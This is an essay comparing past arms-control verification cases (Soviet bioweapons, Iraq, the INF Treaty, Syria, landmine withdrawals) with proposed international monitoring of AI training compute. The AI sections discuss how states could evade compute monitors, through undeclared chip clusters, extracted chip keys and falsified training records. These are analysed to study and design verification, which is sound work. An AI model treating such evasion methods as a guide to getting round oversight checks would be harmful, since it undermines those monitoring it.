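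At the end of 1971, months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, many of them in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of agent within a year of receiving the order. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest such programme any country has undertaken.

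Outsiders had suspicions long before they had proof. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In its 1984 compliance report, which Ford quotes, the United States correctly accused Moscow of keeping an offensive programme, but in the same passage it also accused Moscow of supplying and using toxin weapons, which many allies and scientists doubted. Firm evidence came only in October 1989, nearly eighteen years after the decision to expand, when the director of a major laboratory defected to Britain.

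The programme continued even after there was proof of it. American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow about it up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo documents show that Gorbachev knew of the programme, but he denied it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992 and promised to dismiss the officials in charge, but they kept their posts. Russia also agreed that year to open its military laboratories, then dragged out the talks on access until they ended in 1996. Three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) adds that Russian officials have since gone back to calling the work defensive. Official documents from the period of the decision remain secret, so most of what outsiders know comes from former Biopreparat staff, who were not cleared to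 learn why the leadership made its choices.

Inspections would have made this programme riskier and more expensive, since plants that can produce thousands of tons are hard to disguise completely. But inspectors would have needed access to sites that Moscow had not declared, and weapons fermenters can also make vaccines. The Soviet Union would almost certainly have refused a treaty that allowed this access in 1972. The events of 1990 to 1996 also suggest that detection alone would not have been enough.

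Without inspections, the United States also could not prove that it was complying. Until mid-1971, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports that the American programme was continuing in secret. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concludes that this deception did not influence the Soviet decision. Still, a Soviet official who believed the reports could not have asked for an inspection to check them.

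### Iraq, and what inspectors were allowed to ask

During the 1980s, inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year to check that declared reactor fuel was still there, and it was. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on enriching uranium in other buildings on the same site and at places it had never declared. It began its secret enrichment work after Israel bombed one of its reactors in 1981. Its main method was a wartime American technique that other countries considered obsolete, so few people were looking for the equipment.

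Foreign intelligence did little better. When the United States and its allies began bombing Iraq in January 1991, the nuclear programme had been running for about nine years, but their target list included only two nuclear sites. Inspectors later found more than twenty. The programme was discovered because Iraq lost the war and the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. An Iraqi who had fled described the enrichment equipment, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying it away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

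The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had the right to request special inspections of undeclared sites, but it lacked the information to know which sites to request. Better monitoring might have made more difference in Iraq than in the Soviet case, because Iraq was weaker and relied on imported equipment. It is less certain that other governments would have responded, since several Western and Arab states were backing Iraq in its war with Iran and did little when United Nations investigators confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons.

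Before the discovery, the agency's inspectors checked whether declared nuclear material was where it should be. After 1991, governments also wanted to know whether a state had material or plants it had not declared. The agency's board first reaffirmed the right to special inspections and told states to report new plants before building them. In 1997 it approved the Model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their existing agreements.

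A state that accepts the protocol has to describe its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, workshops that make centrifuge parts and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for other buildings on a site they are already inspecting. They can also wipe surfaces for microscopic particles, which may reveal enrichment long after the equipment has gone. The host can ease the transparency–security trade-off by covering displays or restricting routes to protect secrets, as long as inspectors can still answer the question they came to investigate.

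About 140 states have the protocol in force. It would probably have made Iraq's programme much harder to hide, especially at Tuwaitha, but a government planning a secret programme can decline to sign. Syria never accepted the protocol, and the agency learned of a suspected Syrian reactor only after Israel bombed it in 2007. Iran applied the protocol from 2016 until February 2021. Because so many states have accepted the protocol, a refusal now gives other governments some reason for suspicion.

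### A missile nobody had the right to look for

The INF Treaty banned a class of missiles permanently but provided for only thirteen years of inspections, three while the two sides destroyed their missiles and ten afterwards. Koch and colleagues write that ten years seemed adequate or better at the time, and warn negotiators not to weaken verification because relations have improved. The inspections ended in 2001. According to Ford, Russia probably began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s and was flight-testing it in 2008. The United States first raised the matter with Moscow in May 2013 and accused it publicly in 2014.

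Part of the delay came from how Russia tested the missile. The treaty allowed tests of sea-launched missiles from a fixed launcher on land. Dan Coats, then US director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had flown the missile well beyond the 500-kilometre limit from a fixed launcher and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could pass as legal on its own, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

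Simply extending the old inspections would probably not have exposed it. They covered declared bases and the gates of a factory that made ballistic missiles, while a different company developed the 9M729. Broader inspections could have helped more with the accusations that followed. Inspectors might have been able to check Russia's complaint that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles. In January 2019 Russia displayed the 9M729's canister to foreign officers and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres. American officials stayed away, arguing that looking at a parked missile cannot establish its range.

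Russia also had reasons to cheat that inspectors could not have removed. Ford writes that Russia had openly wanted to end or change the treaty since at least 2004. Countries near Russia, including China, were free to build the missiles Russia had given up. The United States had a similar complaint. Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95 percent of China's land-based missiles would have violated the treaty if China had been a member. The United States announced in February 2019 that it would withdraw and left that August. Russian cheating gave it a strong legal and political case for leaving, and China's arsenal made staying less attractive.

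Russia's compliance with New START during these years seems to support the institutionalists, because the same government was in power and the main difference appears to be inspection. But New START also gave Russia more of what it wanted, including equal limits with the United States, so Russia had less reason to cheat.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides for inspections, and in Russia, as in Iraq, inspectors reliably checked what the state chose to show them. Russia destroyed its declared stockpile under their supervision, but it also kept an undeclared programme, according to the American compliance reports that Ford cites, and used a nerve agent in an attempted assassination in Britain in 2018. Members may demand a visit to any site in another member's territory, but none has ever done so.

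### Chemical weapons in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention to avoid an attack. In August 2013 its forces fired sarin, a nerve agent, into the suburbs of Damascus and killed more than 1,400 people by the American government's count. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia proposed a way to avoid them. Syria then declared about 1,300 tons of chemical weapons and ingredients, which international teams removed or destroyed. Koch and colleagues find that governments in the cases they studied more often violated agreements they were forced to accept, and Syria also violated the convention after joining under threat.

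From 2014, Syrian government helicopters dropped chlorine on opposition areas, and in April 2017 the government used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun. The Global Public Policy Institute, a research organisation in Berlin, counted 336 chemical attacks in Syria up to 2019. It attributed about 98 percent to the government and found that around nine in ten came after the attack of August 2013.

Weak monitoring played some part, because Syria had evidently declared only some of its weapons, and inspectors spent years asking about gaps in its account. But investigators could show who was using chemical weapons. A joint team from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, and in November 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate. The other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not suspend Syria's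 voting rights until 2021.

The Syrian government had very likely never internalised the norm against chemical weapons, but it is harder to say how far the norm failed elsewhere. Conventional weapons killed hundreds of thousands of Syrians, but it was chemical attacks that led the United States to bomb government targets in April 2017 and, with Britain and France, in April 2018. The Syrian government also always denied using chemical weapons, which would have been pointless if nobody cared. A realist can reply that the strikes lasted a few hours and that Russia protected its ally throughout. Reports of chemical attacks became rare after April 2018, but it is unclear whether this was more because of the second round of strikes or because the government had by then recaptured most of the places it had been gassing.

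### The landmine ban near Russia's border

The landmine convention, signed in Ottawa in 1997, bans its members from using, making or keeping anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". Members report on their own stocks, and campaigners check the reports. According to the newsletter Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines, although the United States, China and Russia never joined.

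In March 2025 ministers from Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland soon followed. All five were out by 20 February 2026, leaving 162 members. They withdrew openly instead of cheating, and no violation had been missed, so weak monitoring doesn't explain why they left. Either the norm against mines had never taken hold in these countries, or a new threat overrode it.

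Finland provides the best evidence that the norm against landmines never took hold. When Finland joined the ban in 2012, Finns overwhelmingly believed that their country's defence depended on mines (Majamaa 2017, *A Small Sacrifice for Security*). Finland joined anyway because its leaders thought a cohesive international community was also good for its security. That is closer to what Johnston calls social influence than to persuasion. Finland did comply, and had destroyed its last mines by 2015 (Landmine Monitor, *Mine Ban Policy*). Ten years later its parliament voted by 157 to 18 to leave (Counter-IED Report, *Finland exits landmine ban treaty amid defence shift*). Finland now plans to buy a million mines for €100 million, with production starting in 2028 (Zaghloul 2026, *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*).

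The Baltic states are a less clear case. According to *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2025), Lithuania joined the mine ban treaty in 2003, Estonia in 2004 and Latvia in 2005. All three entered NATO and the European Union in 2004, when they had good reason to show that they belonged. But the Institute of International Relations in Prague (IIR, 2026) describes Lithuanians as coming to see mines less as a humanitarian taboo and more as a practical tool, which implies that there had been a taboo. It also argues that leaving as a group made the exit look like a legitimate response to danger and reduced the stigma. Governments would not need that protection if the norm had lost all its force.

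Other evidence suggests that a threat overrode a real norm. All five countries kept the ban after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and for three years after it invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. They gave the required six months' notice before leaving. The Finnish foreign ministry's *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* states that the country remains committed to the convention's humanitarian objectives, though such a public statement is weak evidence of belief.

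Doubts about American protection added to the new threat from Russia. FOI's *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study of Finland from Sweden's defence research agency, gives most weight to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics based on the war in Ukraine. It also lists political changes in Finland and the United States, and Finland's population and economy. The Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* notes that the announcement followed suggestions from the United States that it might attach conditions to defending its allies. A small country that doubts its ally has more use for landmines, which are cheap and slow an invader.

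Norway is a useful comparison because it also borders Russia. It hosted the final negotiations on the convention in 1997, and in March 2025 its foreign minister criticised the planned withdrawals, according to Defensemirror.com's *Norway Slams Poland, Baltic States for Withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025). Norway, an early champion of the ban, therefore kept it while Finland, a reluctant member, gave it up, as constructivists would predict. But Norway's border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north, while Finland's is more than 1,300 kilometres long, so mines would be much more useful to Finland.

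Finland's defence establishment probably never internalised the norm, while Lithuania seems to have had a real but limited commitment that did not last. Settling either case would require private government records.

The case supports realism more strongly if the norm was internalised and then overridden, because that would show that even officials who believed in a rule dropped it once their country's survival seemed to be at stake. The Heritage Foundation's *Facing Russia's Threat, European Nations Reject Landmine Ban* takes roughly this view when it argues that the treaty's lofty goals could not withstand harsh realities. If the norm was never internalised, the withdrawals show only that states keep promises when doing so requires little sacrifice, which realists already believed, and leave open whether a deeper norm would have survived.

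Constructivists can more easily accept that a norm never took hold, but if they decide that a norm was shallow only after states abandon it, no withdrawal can count as evidence against their theory. Realists have the same problem when they call a power shift significant only because a regime collapsed. Constructivists could avoid it by judging each member's commitment in advance, for instance from how early it joined, whether its generals objected and whether it campaigned for the rule abroad, and then checking which members leave when they face a similar threat.

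The answer also affects what a government should do. If a norm is shallow, more training and contact before a crisis might strengthen it. If a threat can override a deep norm, supporters of the rule need to address the threat, perhaps by offering another means of defence.

Ukraine could not withdraw in the same way, because the convention does not let a state leave while it is at war. It instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which Landmine Monitor (2025) calls unlawful. Even in wartime, when the temptation to leave is strongest, Ukraine looked for a legal justification before disregarding the ban. The norm may nevertheless be weakening beyond Europe. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* describes a US directive of December 2025 to prepare for wider use of mines. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the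 most since 2020, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the toll partly to new use and production.

### Do treaties restrain states on average?

A collection of failures cannot show whether treaties usually work. Statisticians have tried to find out by comparing members with non-members, most often for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). These comparisons are hard to interpret because states choose which treaties to join. Suppose 20 of 100 countries want nuclear weapons, and the treaty has no effect on any of them.

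| | Join the treaty | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Want nuclear weapons | 4 | 16 |
| Do not want them | 76 | 4 |

Every country that wants nuclear weapons pursues them. That is 4 of the 80 members (5 percent) and 16 of the 20 non-members (80 percent), so the treaty looks extremely effective even though it has restrained nobody. Comparing only the countries that want nuclear weapons would show that the treaty had no effect, since all of them pursue the weapons whether they join or not. But researchers cannot observe what governments want, and a government that wants nuclear weapons has a strong reason to hide it.

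Real states do select treaties this way. Fuhrmann and Li, in *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, studied the 109 states that can join regional nuclear-weapon-free zones. States were less likely to ratify if they had more military conflicts, and so more reason to build a bomb, or more nuclear resources, and so more ability to build one.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most serious attempt to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes their method. Each observation in their data is one country in one year. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT, matched members with non-members that were similar on that estimate and other variables, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons.

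They put a country's yearly probability of pursuit at 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it. Of the 13 earlier studies they reviewed, six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure. If members were less interested in the bomb in ways researchers did not measure, the estimate overstates the treaty's effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculate that such a difference would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. CSIS considers the finding strong evidence if hidden differences are limited, but doubts that statistics can ever fully settle the question, because nobody can assign countries to treaties at random.

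Secret programmes also bias the data, because members have more reason than non-members to hide such work, and more of their cases probably go unrecorded. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, a researcher might have recorded it as a law-abiding member throughout the 1980s. But hidden programmes could explain the whole gap only if about five in six cases among members were missing, assuming that researchers know of all the cases among non-members. That seems unlikely for nuclear weapons, which need large plants and eventually a test. The objection would be much more serious for a similar study of biological weapons.

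Results for other kinds of treaty vary. Lupu had earlier applied a related method to human rights agreements. According to PoliSciData's summary, the convention on women's rights significantly improved states' behaviour, but the conventions on torture and on civil and political rights had no notable effect. Beth Simmons found that states which accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against currency restrictions mostly kept it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that most of this compliance was explained by which states had accepted the rule. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then used matching and still found an effect. Both sides used largely the same data and disagreed mainly about how to correct for selection.

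The NPT estimate also does not show why the treaty works. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* mentions domestic politics and better information, which makes cheating riskier. A realist could add that powerful states threaten members that cheat. Each of these three mechanisms would produce the same gap between members and non-members.

### When monitoring and norms fail together

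The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so other countries could not see that its norm did not constrain the Soviet officials who mattered. For most of the 1970s the convention looked like a success. Koch and colleagues argue that such agreements can still be worth having because they set international norms. That may be true for most members, but without monitoring nobody can tell which members have accepted the norm, and one large country that has not accepted it can matter more than many that have.

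Norms also affect how states break rules. The Soviet Union could have refused to sign the convention, and Russia could have left the INF Treaty legally at six months' notice, but both preferred to stay in and lie. The norm was apparently strong enough to make open refusal embarrassing but too weak to stop the weapons, and poor monitoring let both states avoid the embarrassment. Finland and its neighbours had less to gain from secrecy. They wanted Russia to know that an invasion would run into mines, and an army cannot easily train thousands of conscripts to lay mines in secret.

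Better monitoring may therefore lead some states that would have cheated secretly to leave an agreement openly rather than comply. That still gives the other side more time to respond. If the INF Treaty's monitoring had detected the 9M729 at its first flight tests, Russia might have had to choose between the missile and the treaty around 2008. European governments would then have had about five more years to prepare for either choice.

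## What would AI compute monitoring watch, and where would it be weak?

An agreement on AI, like one on missiles, could aim mainly to give each side early warning. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China must each declare in advance any AI training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on specified chips. Such runs would be legal only if the developer declared them and allowed monitoring, but neither country would have to stop improving its AI.

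National law would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access to a site when something looked wrong. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one. Other countries that host chips would have to cooperate too. Daley assumes that both governments want such a deal, but a country with a large lead might not.

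### Why chips are a good thing to count

Training a large AI model means running enormous numbers of simple calculations, called floating-point operations or FLOP, on thousands of chips for months. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 of them a second at best. If it manages 40 percent of that in practice, one H100 needs about 290 days for 10^22 operations, and 10,000 H100s can do 10^26 in the same time. (Newer chips are faster, so these round numbers are only a guide.)

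Very few companies can make such chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the supply chain. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The parties to an agreement could track nearly every new AI chip by monitoring a handful of factories.

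The chips are also hard to hide in large numbers. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts around the clock and need cooling equipment to match. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, prefer tracking chips to tracking electricity or algorithms because the other two have broader uses.

Daley places these clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. Like silos, they are large and stay in one place, but the same building may serve a chatbot company, an intelligence agency and a military programme. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, a cluster is easy to distinguish from an ordinary warehouse, but its forbidden uses are hard to distinguish from its permitted ones.

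### From the factory to the training run

Monitoring would start with a registry of chips. Each new chip would enter the registry at the factory, and the parties would then follow it through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. Owners would declare their existing chips, and inspectors would count them. Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend following chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres, partly because developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). A registry depends more on the cooperation of manufacturers and owners than on new technology.

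Inspectors can already visit chip factories and data centres, count the chips, compare the count with the registry and install cameras to check that none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as currently deployable, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which would include taking sample chips apart and watching continuously for deception, are not yet feasible.

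Export controls offer a chance to practise monitoring AI compute. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses video tours of data centres in which a remote auditor directs the camera, and rates the method as relatively established. Audits of how much computing a cloud company provides to each customer are newer. Both methods are fairly invasive. Checking whether a customer's stated use fits its line of business is less invasive, but a false customer could presumably invent a plausible business.

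Counting chips does not show what they are used for, so the next measure is a tamper-evident record of their use. Scher and Thiergart call this method compute accounting. A data centre lists its chips' activities, lets others verify the list, and shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation.

The precision this requires depends on the threshold. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.26 × 10^26 operations in a year. If the threshold is 10^26, the operator has to account for only about 21 percent of that capacity, because the rest would not be enough for a forbidden run. At a threshold of 10^25 the operator must account for 92 percent, and at 10^24 for more than 99 percent. Power meters accurate to within 5 percent would be good enough at 10^25 but not precise enough at 10^24. If a country has ten such data centres and can link them, their unexplained capacity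 adds up, so the amount allowed at each site has to be ten times smaller.

Researchers are still working on how to make the records trustworthy. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence at the link between a data centre and the outside world, where all the traffic has to pass, instead of at each chip. The method does not address undeclared chips. Another approach would restrict what the chips can do, which would leave less to verify. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, say 128 at a time, with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could still run models that answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a larger training run. They think this is possible with minor changes to existing technology.

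A monitor could also test a record by re-running part of the declared work. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training. The monitor would pick a stretch between two copies, repeat the training from the first copy and check that it produces the second. Twenty random checks would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one false stretch if a tenth of the stretches were false, but only an 18 percent chance if one in a hundred were.

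Re-running needs a data centre that both countries trust with the developer's code and data, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to arrange. Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to find ways to detect code or data designed to fool a partial re-run.

On-chip mechanisms could eventually replace some of the inspectors. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers at known locations. Nothing travels faster than light, so an answer that returns within two milliseconds cannot have come from more than 300 kilometres away. But the chip has to sign its answer with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Other designs would log what a chip runs, or put a secure processor next to the chip to compare the chip's memory with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could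 design and test one version of the secure processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Some security features of this kind are already common in AI chips, because customers want protection from hackers. It is much harder to protect a chip from a government that owns it and can take it to a laboratory. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both the on-chip methods and the external sensors until research advances substantially.

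Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage need little new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Even the huge Soviet biological weapons programme went unproven for years.

### How the main proposals differ

Most proposals draw on the same list of measures but for different purposes. A 2025 report by Ben Harack and others at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative covers many of the same topics as Baker and colleagues. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which provides the text of a treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction.

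| Proposal | Purpose | Compute threshold | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Survey of ways to locate chips, rule out large training runs and check tests of AI models | Left open | Inspections now, better hardware later |
| Baker and colleagues | Framework for checking any rule on large-scale AI | Left open | Six overlapping layers: chip features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence |
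| Harack and others | Survey of verification for international AI governance | Left open | Inspections of factories and data centres, devices on and beside chips, satellites, power monitoring |
| Scher and colleagues | Draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence | Ban above 10^24 operations, monitoring above 10^22 | Moving chips into monitored sites, and restricting research |

Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about acting soon. They think countries could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, because inspectors with enough access can substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues put more weight on confidentiality, so their conclusions depend more on further research. Relying on access instead of technology is reasonable if governments are frightened enough to allow it. Otherwise, the transparency–security trade-off remains a serious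 obstacle, because most of the methods ready today require letting foreign inspectors into the facilities.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that declared models were produced as claimed, that those models have the required properties, that known data centres have no unexplained activity, and that no hidden data centres exist. A cheat will exploit whichever task the regime does worst, so excellent records at declared sites are of little use if a hidden site is easy to run.

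Within each task, the layers are meant to back one another up. If a cheater had an even chance of getting past each of six independent layers, it would have less than a 2 percent chance of getting past all six. But the layers are probably not that independent. Whistleblowers, interviews and spies all depend on somebody talking, so a small and loyal team could defeat all three.

The draft treaty is by far the strictest of the four. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, less than developers used to train some openly available models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1. By the rough figures above, a single H100 could reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations in about ten months. The treaty would therefore forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need roughly five years to reach the 10^24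 limit.

Other groups have proposed limits from 10^25 to 10^27. The proposals differ mostly because the groups disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much margin to leave. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would be particularly dangerous, and that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They propose working toward the treaty in stages, starting with transparency measures.

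### Daley's feedback loop

In Daley's case, the secretariat might judge whether a training run stayed below the threshold by asking how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers would also show how fast a country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do military work and how a leading laboratory organises its research.

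Even summary data can reveal sensitive information. Regular reports that a laboratory is complying may reveal the timing of its experiments, and records of broken chips may reveal how reliable a country's computing is. The other side can combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. It can also keep the data and analyse them again in a few years with better AI, so a cautious government has to consider what its rival might learn later as well as now.

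Daley argues that these problems make one another worse. A government that fears spying restricts what it hands over, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Generals, legislators and officials who must approve the agreement then use that doubt to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and increases the fear of spying. Better AI analysis may help the monitor find violations, but it can also make agreement harder because it makes every piece of data more revealing.

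In Coe and Vaynman's terms, political pressure keeps raising the minimum monitoring one side needs, while better analysis lowers the maximum the other can allow. The loop is plausible because both parts appeared in the test ban talks, but it need not always run this way. Better analysis also lets a monitor learn more from satellites and from the data it already has, so it needs less access. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for AI, and Daley argues for the loop without testing it.

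Daley's remedy is a requirement called filterability. The monitoring system should make evidence of compliance separable from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. A promise from inspectors to ignore what they happen to see would not be enough. The X-ray scanner used under the INF Treaty did something similar for missiles.

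Cryptography may be able to do the same for computing. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything more, so a laboratory might prove that a run stayed below the threshold without showing its code. Daley notes that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it conjecture that a whole regime could do this against a hostile state. No design can control what spies learn elsewhere.

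Daley also wants both countries to test monitoring systems together before their negotiating positions harden, as the Group of Scientific Experts did for seismology. That group took twenty years, which is far too slow for AI. The tests should include deliberate attempts to defeat the system, with published margins of uncertainty, so that opponents cannot treat every possible evasion as proof that the agreement is worthless. Such tests would at least make it easier to tell sincere doubts from tactical ones.

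A warning would also come too late if the secretariat discovered a forbidden run only after the developer had trained and copied the model. The secretariat would need to receive records during training, and the parties would need a quick procedure for challenging a suspicious run.

### The chips nobody declared

All of this covers only the chips that monitors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide the job into three problems: preventing violations at declared sites, preventing the diversion of new chips, and finding capacity that is already hidden. They reviewed eight proposals and found that most of the attention went to declared sites.

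Monitoring would probably fail first at finding hidden computing capacity. At a declared site, monitors can check each chip and, as a last resort, cut the power. New chips come from a few factories, which governments could close in the worst case. Monitors have no such fallback for hidden chips, because they cannot cut the power to a building they have not found.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide but had located the buildings that house only 15 percent of them. Epoch looked only for very large sites and used public sources, so this figure overstates how hard the chips are to find. It could name the owning company for 15.7 million chips. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mix of small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of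 these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That is a rough ceiling on the size of a hidden cluster, and there is no evidence that one exists.

Satellites find big data centres reliably. In one open study, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed four smaller ones. A 10-megawatt data centre, which holds about 10,000 H100s, needs large cooling equipment that looks unusual for a site of its size. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooler as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container with nothing unusual on the outside.

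Power records have the same weakness. An electricity company can see that a site draws 10 megawatts day and night, but cryptocurrency miners and smelters have similar demand. A site that draws 100 kilowatts is hard to tell apart from millions of ordinary commercial customers.

The number of sites to check also grows as the size threshold falls. The world has somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If remote sensing correctly cleared 99 out of every 100 innocent sites, about 300 of 30,000 candidates would still need a visit, far more than the handful of inspections a year that the two sides argued over in the test ban talks.

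The evidence for these limits is thin. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may be much better at detecting sites than public research suggests. A state trying to hide a site could also conceal it better than the study implies. Koopmanschap and Barten say monitors cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state is actively concealing its work, though they think the larger size would be difficult to hide.

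Starting the registry early is probably the best protection against hidden sites. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, monitors have to find hidden capacity only once, when the agreement begins, and the hidden chips grow old. Each year without a registry adds to the number of chips that monitors would later have to find. Scher and colleagues reject plans that track only new chips because the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips there are, even if they become a small share of the total.

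### How better methods erode a threshold

A threshold set at a fixed number of operations also becomes less useful over time, because developers keep learning to get the same capability from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and others (2024) that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year.

Suppose the United States and China set their threshold at 10^26 operations because they worry about what a model trained at that scale could do. If nothing else changes, after n years a developer needs only 10^26 / 3^n operations to build an equally capable model. The table applies this to a training run of about 290 days on H100s.

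| Years after signing | Operations needed | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | 10,000 | 10 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3,300 | 3.3 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1,100 | 1.1 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 370 | 0.4 MW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 120 | 0.1 MW |

After one year, anyone can build the worrying model without declaring it. After about four years, the chips it needs nearly fit in the shipping container. Chips that do more work per watt would shorten this further.

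The estimate averages past years, but progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. If the computation needed fell tenfold each year instead of threefold, it would drop from 10^26 to 10^24 in two years.

Recent models suggest that this erosion is already well under way. An American executive order of 2023, later revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than that, in many cases far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, adds that these included models that advanced the state of the art. If Daley's agreement had used the 10^26 threshold,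 it would have given no warning of those models.

The parties could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but that would cover more companies and require more exact accounting. Monitors would also have to search for smaller buildings, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that search to fail. Both governments would have to agree to every reduction, unless the treaty made it automatic.

Scher and colleagues would instead slow the erosion by restricting research on more efficient training. They argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so interviews and whistleblowers could reveal forbidden work. Monitoring research gives up the main advantage of monitoring compute, which is that chips are physical objects. Ideas can spread in conversation, and ordinary engineering may produce the same efficiency gains without anyone intending to break a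 rule.

How much the erosion matters depends on what the agreement is for. A treaty meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability gets weaker every year. An agreement meant only to alert each side to the other's largest projects could remain useful for longer, provided the most advanced models still need exceptionally large runs and the parties adjust the threshold to catch them.

### Capability without a bigger training run

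Developers can also improve a model without training a larger one. Most training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as mathematics and programming, and the developer's software rewards success. A finished model can also give better answers without another training run if it uses more computation on each one.

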